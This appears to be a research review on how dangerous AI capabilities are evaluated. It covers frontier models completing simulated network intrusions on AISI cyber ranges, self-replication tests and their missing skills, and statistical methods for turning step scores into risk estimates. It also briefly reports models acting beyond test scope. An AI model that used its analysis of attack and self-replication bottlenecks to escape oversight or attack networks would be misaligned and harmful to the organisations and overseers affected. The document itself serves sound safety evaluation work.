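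The ability to combine skills is probably part of what is missing. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a plan with branches or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that testing only separate tasks underestimates the risk. The opposite seems true, at least for a model acting alone, because a test that hides such failures makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Separate tests could instead underestimate the risk because a model attempting a whole attack may find an easier route than the one evaluators had in mind.

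The difficulty of combining skills also offers less protection than it did. In its later work on scoring, Irregular reports that models can now link separate tasks into full operations, and mentions a group of AI agents that sustained an intrusion for several days. An evaluator who trusted the earlier finding would have relied too heavily on a weakness that later models were overcoming.

### A network with no planted route

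The Last Ones contains a chain of planted weaknesses. AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger protections and no planted way in. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further GPT-6 Astra run cut short by an infrastructure problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

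Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models tested hypotheses about the systems and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This suggests they can do more than follow a familiar sequence of steps.

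The result surprised AISI. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range had taken five months to build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. No earlier model had made partial progress on it that could have served as a warning.

Scores on separate challenges rose less sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of the challenges in Irregular's evaluation, and GPT-6 Astra solved 38%. On Zero Energy, an end-to-end test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The comparison is rough because these are different tests by different organisations, but it shows that end-to-end results can change completely when separate skills improve substantially but incompletely. This may be because an attack with several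 hard steps becomes feasible only when a model is good enough at all of them.

Zero Energy also shows a limit of capability maps. Evaluators can test the parts of an attack in advance only if they know what the parts are. AISI had not planted an attack route in the network, so it could not have listed beforehand every skill the models would use. For a network like this, letting the model attempt the whole attack may be the only way to find out which skills matter.

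### How closely the simulations resemble real attacks

AISI describes its ranges as chains that begin at the point of initial network access, so they leave out one part of a complete attack, which is getting into the network. In the earlier example of stolen customer records, the ranges would test movement and extraction but not entry. A model that finishes The Last Ones could be very useful to a criminal who already has access, but much less useful to one who does not.

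AISI had intended to make the start of Zero Energy harder, but Mathur reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than planned, though they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to correct this and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the results should show whether getting into the network is now a bottleneck.

The lack of active defenders is probably a more serious limitation. On the earlier ranges, a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security notes that no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI also switched off one of the usual Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

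AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable for what the models can do on the range, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner might improve their performance. But the results do not set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies, because a model that finishes every run against an undefended network could fail most of the time against a good security team.

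AISI also tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, which is the right way to measure capability. Users of the public versions would face restrictions, but these may not matter for long. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer, expects models with comparable abilities and publicly available weights during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

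Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a different argument from some sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but little evidence about the model's capability, because a catastrophe would also require someone willing to cause it, a way past the safeguards and a suitable target. Incidents in 2026 did show such abilities outside tests, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department that The Jakarta Post mentions.

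Better simulations will be expensive. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that the results would then depend on the defenders' skill. If a model fails against an excellent security team, evaluators won't know how it would do against an average one, so they would need to repeat the test with teams of different ability.

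### Self-replication

Self-replication is also a chain of separate skills, and in 2025 AISI introduced RepliBench, which tests them separately.

Testing skills separately is useful because a model can fail to complete the chain for very different reasons. For example, the models that Grey and Segerie described in September 2025 had trouble with identity checks and with building installations that would keep running.

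The two missing skills may not improve in the same way. Keeping an installation running is ordinary technical work, and developers want their models to get better at it. Passing an identity check depends partly on how strict the check is, so a cloud provider could make self-replication harder by checking its customers more carefully, even if the models stayed the same. Evaluators would then have to update their tests, since a model that passed last year's checks might fail the current ones.

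The endpoint of self-replication is also harder to define. An attack on a simulated company ends when the model has the data, but self-replication could mean anything from one copy that runs for an hour before someone shuts it down to copies that survive for months while people try to remove them. A useful end-to-end test has to specify how long the copies must last and who is trying to stop them.

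Such a test would be harder to run safely than a test of a network attack. A simulation would need convincing substitutes for cloud providers and payment services, while using real ones would risk releasing a model that evaluators could not easily recover. Even on cyber ranges, models sometimes go beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 such events in an evaluation that began in July 2026, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

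In December 2025, after RepliBench, AISI published its Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the report found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. This limits what the results show about capability, because a model that succeeds in a simplified experiment might fail against real obstacles. The report also found that none of the models showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this finding concerns only their propensity.

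### Did the parts come first?

In computer attacks, models succeeded at separate skills well before they could finish a complete chain. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, and it reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones a year later. This order is expected, because a model cannot finish a chain without every skill the chain requires. The length of the delay is more informative because it measures how much warning the separate tests gave.

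That year of warning may not be typical. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April 2026, but a newer version finished it by May. If AISI had measured only complete attacks on Zero Energy, it would have had no warning from that range. Tests of separate skills can give earlier notice, but the time between the first good scores and the first complete attack seems too variable for a developer to rely on.

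The evidence on self-replication fits the same pattern, because by 2025 models had some of the necessary skills and lacked others. This evidence doesn't show how long a model will take to acquire the rest. The failures that Grey and Segerie described are also weak evidence about newer models. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days, and a model that can sustain difficult technical work for that long may well be better at keeping an installation running. Evaluators would have to repeat the component tests to find out.

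## Combining scores for the parts into an estimate of the whole

Tests of separate skills give an evaluator a list of scores, but a decision about a model depends on how likely harm is. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, and left the question of which combinations matter most to later research. The last step of the usual testing procedure is to combine the separate results into one overall probability, but Balesni and colleagues observe that evaluators usually don't assign explicit probabilities.

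### From test results to a capability level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simple procedure for measuring a model's capability level in a single skill. The evaluator sorts the tasks by difficulty, runs each one several times, and calculates the success rate at each difficulty. The rates usually fall across three zones. The model nearly always completes the easy tasks, succeeds less often over a middle range, and almost certainly can't complete the tasks beyond it. The evaluator chooses a threshold in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that threshold.

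Irregular acknowledges that this loses information, but argues that people who make decisions often need one number. The loss can be large, as two invented models show:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 80% | 12% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 0% |

Both curves cross 10% just above difficulty 4, so both models get the same level. But model A would be far more useful to a criminal whose attack consists mostly of tasks at difficulty 3.

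An average success rate can also be ambiguous. A rate of 10% could mean that a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. With 20 independent attempts at each task, the first model would solve about 88% of the tasks, while the second would still solve 10%. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate for each task as well as the average.

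Evaluators often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which can be misleading. Gekker and colleagues point out that some cryptography exercises take a long time only because a computer has to try many possible keys. Tasks of the same length can also differ in other ways. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) scored tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than their length predicted.

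The level also depends on how much money, time or tokens the evaluator uses. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of that amount. A single level applies to only one amount, so an attacker who uses ten times as much as the evaluator might get a higher level from the same model.

### Sets of requirements

Irregular gets from capability levels to risks by listing the combinations of capabilities that could make a threat scenario happen. Each combination specifies a minimum level for each capability in it, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. The earlier example of customer records stolen from a company's network has two combinations. The first requires writing deceptive messages, moving between machines and extracting data, and the second replaces writing deceptive messages with finding software flaws.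 A model that writes excellent messages but cannot move between machines meets neither, because both require movement.

This is better than averaging the levels, because a higher message score would raise the average even for a model that could not move at all. But the minimum levels are hard to set. Suppose the evaluator defines each level by a 10% success rate, and a model just meets all three requirements in a set. If the steps are independent, the model will complete all three in a row one time in a thousand. To succeed 10% of the time overall, it would need a success rate of about 46% on each step. But if an attacker can try each step up to 20 times without losing progress, a 10% success rate per attempt gives an overall success rate of about 68%.

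This kind of rule also treats a model that narrowly misses one requirement the same as a model with no relevant skills. Estimating a probability avoids this, but someone still has to decide what probability is too high. Gekker and colleagues note that whether a 5% success rate is dangerous depends on the threat scenario.

### Formulas for AND, OR and the weakest link

Let a and b be the probabilities that a model succeeds at two steps. The probability that it completes both steps, or that it completes at least one, also depends on how the two successes are related.

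| Assumption | Both steps required (AND) | Either step enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | a × b | 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) |
| Weakest link | The smaller of a and b | The larger of a and b |
| Dependence unknown | From a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b | From the larger of a and b to a + b (or 1, if that is more) |

The weakest-link rule is correct when the model succeeds at the easier step every time it succeeds at the harder one. When both steps are required, the rule's estimate is also the highest probability of completing the whole task that the scores allow.

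To apply the formulas to the company example, suppose a model has these invented scores: deceptive message 0.8, software flaw 0.3, movement 0.5 and extraction 0.9. If all the steps are independent, the probability of getting in by a message or a flaw is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, and

P(theft) = 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.387

The two routes share the movement and extraction steps, so a thief who gets in but cannot move has failed on both. Treating the routes as separate attacks therefore gives an estimate that is too high. The route through a message has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the route through a flaw has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135. Combining them with the OR formula gives 1 − 0.64 × 0.865 = 0.446, which would be right only if the thief had a second, independent try at moving and extracting.

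If nobody knows how the steps are related, the probability that the theft succeeds could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. It can't exceed 0.5 because the thief needs movement, which succeeds in only half of attempts. It is lowest if the flaw works only when the message would have worked too, and if failures at different steps never coincide. Entry then fails in 20% of attempts, movement in another 50% and extraction in another 10%, which leaves 20% that succeed.

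This range is wide, and independence is often a poor assumption. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one hidden condition determines the outcome of every attempt. For instance, a model might succeed at every step if the company uses software it knows well, and fail at every step otherwise. If 10% of companies use that software, each of two steps has a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the model completes both steps at 10% of companies. The earlier finding that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others does not settle how strong such dependence is, because it comes from comparing different models rather than different attempts by one model.

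### Finding the bottleneck

Evaluators can also use the formula to find the bottleneck, the part whose improvement would most raise the probability of the whole. In this example, the bottleneck is movement. Raising its score from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the probability of theft from 0.387 to 0.697, while raising the message score to 1 increases it only to 0.45.

| Score raised by 0.1 | New probability of theft | Increase |
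|---|---|---|
| Movement, to 0.6 | 0.464 | 0.077 |
| Extraction, to 1.0 | 0.430 | 0.043 |
| Deceptive message, to 0.9 | 0.419 | 0.032 |
| Software flaw, to 0.4 | 0.396 | 0.009 |

Finding flaws has the lowest score, but improving it matters least because the model already has a good alternative. When the steps are independent, the bottleneck is always the lowest-scoring step among those with no alternative.

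The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what the model could do with a human partner. If the thief can handle movement himself, the movement score becomes 1 and the probability of theft rises to 0.774. If he brings a stolen password instead, the entry score becomes 1, but the probability of theft is only 0.45.

### Long chains

When a task has many steps, a small change in reliability per step can greatly change how often a model completes the task. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of 32 independent steps completes all of them 0.95³² of the time, or 19%. If the steps are independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and doubling the completion rate to 60% takes only 98.4% per step. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, note that this effect can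 make a capability seem to emerge suddenly when the per-step error rate has improved only slightly.

Real steps are rarely equally hard. If all the steps on the AI Security Institute's 32-step range had been equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would have completed about 18 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts but averaged 22 steps. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, but harder later steps would produce a gap in this direction.

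In some puzzles, evaluators can reasonably assume that every step is equally difficult. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between pegs. The researchers estimated the success rate per step by running their system on a random subset of the steps, and found that the error rate stayed stable as they added disks. Even a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an average of fewer than one error per million steps. The steps of a network attack vary much more, so evaluators can't expect a sample of them to predict the rest as well.

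### Retries, recovery and other routes

Multiplying the step scores gives the probability of completing a fixed sequence with one try at each step, but a real attacker may try again, correct a mistake or change plans.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, from pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A thief with a 38.7% chance per attempt has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but less than a 1% chance of succeeding all five times. Someone who uses a model for ordinary work cares about reliability, but a thief may need only one success. However, a failed break-in can set off an alarm that prevents further attempts.

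How much retries help also depends on what a failure erases. Suppose a task has four steps, a model succeeds at each with a probability of 10%, and it can make 20 attempts at single steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row and finishes about 0.15% of the time. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total and finishes about 13% of the time. For a task with k steps, a small success probability p at each step and a large number of attempts B, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give these approximations:

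P(finish) ≈ B × pᵏ if every failure erases all progress

P(finish) ≈ (B × p)ᵏ / k! if the model keeps all its progress

They hold only while the overall probability is small. Many computer attacks probably fall between the two cases, because an intruder may keep a password after losing access to a machine.

Recovery from errors has a similar effect within a single attempt. If a model makes a mistake at 5% of steps but notices and fixes half of them, its effective success rate per step is 97.5%. That raises its chance of completing a 32-step task from 19% to about 44%. A test that stops at the first error would not detect the ability to recover.

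The product of the step scores also underestimates the model's chance of success when other routes lead to the goal, because it includes only the planned sequence. It can be too high if the model has trouble combining the steps. An evaluator needs some end-to-end attempts to tell which error is larger.

### Estimating very small success rates

An evaluator learns little from end-to-end attempts when success is rare. If a model completes a task one time in 400, there is a 78% chance that 100 runs will produce no successes. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues proposed two methods for this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and Højmark and colleagues describe and test both.

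The milestone method divides the task into subtasks that the model must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the model from a state in which it has already completed the earlier milestones, measures how often it completes the next one, and multiplies the results:

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone n, given n − 1)

The starting state can come from a solution written by a person or from one of the model's own successful attempts. Suppose the one-in-400 task has two milestones, each with a 5% success rate. With 100 runs at each, the evaluator can expect about five successes per milestone, and the variance of the estimate is roughly a tenth of what 100 complete runs would give. Højmark and colleagues argue mathematically that milestones never increase the variance if the task requires them all.

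The method can produce very low upper limits from few runs. In Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From these results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in one trial. This limit is the top of a one-sided 97.5% credible interval, which means the true probability has a 97.5% chance of lying below it if the assumptions are right. With the same starting assumptions, 40 failures in complete runs would have given a limit of only about 1 in 12. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that the model must pass all four milestones in order.

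The limit also applies to just one trial. Using the same record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single milestones a model could make while its probability of finishing stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The number is at least 169 if failures erase all progress, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, and 10 if the model keeps its progress. They emphasise that these figures depend on the untested assumption that a model does no better in states it reaches by itself than in states evaluators prepare for it.

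Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks where the model fails even with milestones. Each time the model has to act, the evaluator samples N possible responses and ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert reads down the list and picks the first response that seems to make progress. Picking response number i supplies log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information and multiplies the estimated probability of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first response, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

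### How accurate the two methods were

Højmark and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with success rates measured directly. They used ten tasks involving programs, files, logic and arithmetic, several adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 attempted each task 100 times from start to finish, and 100 times at each milestone. For the expert method, the researchers ran each task three times with 16 possible responses at every step.

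The milestone method did well when an attempt counted as a success only if the model submitted every milestone correctly and in order. The measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. The model had succeeded on that task once in 100 attempts, so the measured rate is too uncertain for us to learn much about the error.

The method did worse when only the final answer counted, as it usually does in practice. It underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, by an average of 14 percentage points, and seven measured rates were outside the intervals. These tasks show the range of errors:

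| Task | Correct final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

Some of the seven misses are small enough to be chance. On one task, for example, the measured rate was 76% and the top of the interval was 75.3%. But chance doesn't explain why every error was an underestimate. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to solutions that skip the milestones or complete them in a different order. The largest relative error was on the rarest success, where the estimate was 30 times too low. That figure depends on only three successes, but it is worrying because the method is meant for estimating rare successes.

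Expert best-of-N was much worse. It underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little correlation with the measured rates. The reason is clearest in the doubling task, which has eight easy steps. The method multiplies the estimate by 1/2 at each step even if the model's first response is right, so it gave an estimate of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, for a task the model completed 96% of the time.

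No fixed conversion from bits to probabilities would solve this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing a short greeting, to an easy task. Each step adds at least one bit of expert help but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task would have as many bits as a hard one, and a fixed conversion would give both the same probability even though their success rates are very different. Counting the bits differently might reduce the problem, but Højmark and colleagues doubt it would remove it.

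The expert method can still find rare behaviour, and it works for tasks without clear milestones. It may also help compare two models on the same task if the same expert guides both. Both methods tend to underestimate models, so neither should be used to set an upper limit on a dangerous ability unless the evaluator has good evidence that there is no other route. The test used only ten tasks and two older model families, so the size of the error could be different elsewhere. The cause would remain, and Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex and allow more solutions.

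### Methods proposed since

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering, including weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues have since applied that technique to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

The method starts many responses at once and gives each equal weight. At intervals, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies responses in promising groups and drops some from the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, suppose 4 of 100 responses look promising, with a total weight of 0.04. The method might replace them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0008. If five of those copies end in the rare event and no other responses do, the estimated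 probability is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, although bad groups make it less precise. This is an important advantage over milestones, where a badly chosen sequence makes the estimate systematically too low. An evaluator could use milestones to form the groups, and a model that skipped one would still count if it reached the goal. The experiments involved single responses, such as a toxic story. For a task like a network attack, the evaluator would also have to copy the state of the whole simulated network each time, which is possible but could be expensive.

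Importance sampling is a sounder version of the idea behind expert best-of-N. The evaluator samples from an altered model that produces the rare event more often, then weights each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes an outcome ten times as likely, each occurrence counts as a tenth. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become unstable when the altered model seldom produces some kinds of failure that the original could produce, because the few that do appear get enormous weights. An expert who always guides a model along a familiar route could cause the same problem.

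Other studies have tested related methods on simpler cases. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, by combining samples from several altered versions of the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimated the probability of single tokens. None of these studies shows that the methods work for an agent that uses tools over hundreds of steps, where evaluators of dangerous capabilities most need them.

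A very small estimate is no more trustworthy than the argument behind it, even with a better statistical method. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the calculation and its assumptions are sound. If the chance of a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the result is suspect.

Suppose an evaluator uses milestones to estimate a 1 in 2,700 chance that a model can complete a dangerous task. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the task has a route she has missed, and that the model would then succeed 5% of the time. The overall probability is

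0.9 × 1/2,700 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0053

or about 1 in 190. Running the milestones many more times would barely change this. Even if the first estimate fell to one in a million, the total would still be about 1 in 200, because nearly all of it comes from the missing route. To lower it, she would have to look for other routes or let the model attempt the whole task in its own way.

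## Estimating how strongly an enabling score predicts a harmful ability

Evaluators can multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack only if they know those probabilities. Often they have only a score on a related skill, such as answering virology questions, and must judge how strongly it predicts the harmful ability. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, compare scores across many models, or ask experts.

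### Updating on a pass or a fail

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a harmful ability after a test result. The evaluator needs the probability before the test, called the prior, and the pass rates among models with and without the ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior is 10% and that the test is passed by 95% of models with the ability and 40% of models without it. Then

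P(ability given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 21%

P(ability given a fail) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.9%

A pass roughly doubles the probability that a model has the harmful ability, while a fail divides it by 11. This is the asymmetry described earlier for a skill that the harm requires.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, not the prior. The likelihood ratio is the rate of a result among models with the ability divided by its rate among models without it. Here it is 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, for a pass and 0.05/0.6, or 1/12, for a fail. An evaluator who starts from a prior of 50% would use the same ratios and reach 70% after a pass and 7.7% after a fail. Developers should therefore publish the pass rates they assume as well as their conclusion, so that readers with a different prior can redo the calculation.

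The ratios change with the difficulty of the test:

| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Medium (the example above) | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Nearly every model passes | 99.5% | 97% | 10.2% | 1.8% |

As models improve, a hard test becomes easy. Once nearly every model passes, a pass barely changes the probability that a model has the harmful ability. A fail would still be informative, but fewer than 3% of models would fail.

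The probability that a model has the ability despite failing the medium test also depends on good elicitation. If weak prompting made 20% of the models with the ability fail, instead of 5%, that probability would be 3.6%, about four times as high.

Evaluators can multiply the ratios from several tests only if the results are independent both among models with the ability and among models without it. Two independent passes on the medium test would raise the probability to 39%, but if the second test nearly repeats the first, the probability stays close to 21%. Scores on most benchmarks rise with general capability, so multiplying the ratios from many of them would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

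The main difficulty is finding the pass rates, because this requires models whose harmful ability is already known. Nobody has such models for biological weapons, but a few exist for computer attacks. Among the four models compared earlier on the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises, a pass mark of 60% separates the two that had completed the Institute's simulated company attack from the two that had not. But with only two models in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 16% to 100% among capable models and 0% to 84% among the others. For now, most pass rates in such a calculation will be guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute them.

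### Correlation and general capability

With enough models, an evaluator can measure the link between two scores. Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on virology questions and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on a harmful task, four of the differences are 1, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

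General capability alone could produce such a correlation. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a check for this problem in AI safety tests. They suspected that many of these tests mostly measure general capability, which would let a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation across models between this component and scores on a safety test.

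The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Developers had used both as measures of alignment with human preferences. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

Evaluators can run the same check on a test of an enabling capability, but a high correlation with general capability is less of a problem there. If harmful ability also follows general capability, a virology test that follows it closely may still predict harmful ability well, though it adds little to the general score the evaluator already has. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a test with random scores would also have a low correlation.

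Observational scaling laws, another method from 2024, also summarise models by the principal components of their benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that this treats all variation in a benchmark as real ability, even variation caused by the benchmark's quirks, so the results may not carry over to new tests. It also argues that the first component may be little more than a proxy for model size. The paper proposes using latent factors instead, which separate the variation benchmarks share from the variation specific to each.

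The share of variation that one factor explains also depends on which benchmarks are analyzed. It was 90% for a core set of five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. In the second paper, every benchmark correlated with the factor at more than 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% (0.76 squared) of the variation in each benchmark. The remaining variation, up to 42%, comes from measurement error and specific skills, and an enabling capability that matters independently of general capability must be part of this remainder.

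Some specific skills depart from a model's general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates each model with a single number that predicts most benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that models specialise. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. An evaluator relying on the single number would probably underestimate how well such a model can write attack code. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most academic subjects lie close to general ability, while mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly. Separate tests are most worthwhile in subjects that depart in this way.

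### What a domain score adds

To find out whether a domain score predicts anything beyond general capability, an evaluator can calculate a partial correlation. Let E be the domain score, D the harmful ability and G general capability. Then

r(E, D, holding G constant) = (r(E,D) − r(E,G) × r(D,G)) / √((1 − r(E,G)²) × (1 − r(D,G)²))

Suppose general capability correlates at 0.9 with an enabling score and at 0.8 with a harmful ability. If the score and the ability have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but their partial correlation, with general capability held constant, will be zero. If they correlate at 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is 0.31. A small difference in the ordinary correlation therefore separates a score that adds nothing to the prediction from one that is moderately useful. An evaluator would need about 80 models for an 80% chance of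 detecting a partial correlation of 0.31. If general capability is measured inaccurately, holding the measure constant removes only part of the confounding, so a score that adds nothing can appear to help.

A more practical check is to predict D from G alone, then from G and E together, and see which prediction is more accurate for models left out of the calculation. It is best to leave out all of a developer's models at once. They often share training data and methods, so a rule fitted to one version of a model may predict the next version well without working for other developers' models.

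The distinction matters most when someone has deliberately changed a model. For example, a general score would badly overestimate what the models knew about hazardous biology after the WMDP unlearning experiments. It could also underestimate the hacking ability of a mediocre model trained on attack code.

### Knowledge, defence and harm in twelve models

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures three stages of misuse in the same models. It defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an outside attacker along a path from access to harm, which includes getting past the model's safeguards. The definition of capability used earlier leaves safeguards out. The study tests twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology, drawn from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families and released between March 2023 and August 2026.

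The knowledge test has 3,773 multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues score it with item response theory, which estimates each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty b on one scale:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly 62.5% of the time.

The defence test has 298 scenarios in which an automated attacker presses the model over five rounds, and a higher score means the model revealed less. The harm test has 200 open-ended requests. GPT-4o-mini rated only the answers in which the model complied, judging how usable each would be to someone causing harm.

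| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.557 | 0.022 to 0.875 |
| Knowledge and harm | 0.469 | −0.217 to 0.852 |
| Defence and harm | 0.326 | −0.283 to 0.782 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the measures are not redundant, though they don't claim that they are independent. The intervals are too wide to firmly support even this weaker conclusion. The correlation between knowledge and harm, which is the closest of the three to the link between an enabling and a direct capability, could be anything from slightly negative to very strong. None of the three correlations remains significant after correction for multiple testing. The study also doesn't control for general capability, so even a precise correlation wouldn't show whether knowledge of chemistry and biology in particular mattered.

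Jin and colleagues classify only 304 of the knowledge test's questions as specific to a hazard and the other 3,469 as prerequisite science. Ranking the models on the 304 alone gives almost the same order as ranking them on the whole set (ρ = 0.93), as one would expect if general scientific knowledge largely determines hazardous knowledge. But accuracy was up to 7.3 percentage points lower on the hazard-specific questions, so for these models the general questions predicted the ranking on hazardous knowledge better than the amount of it.

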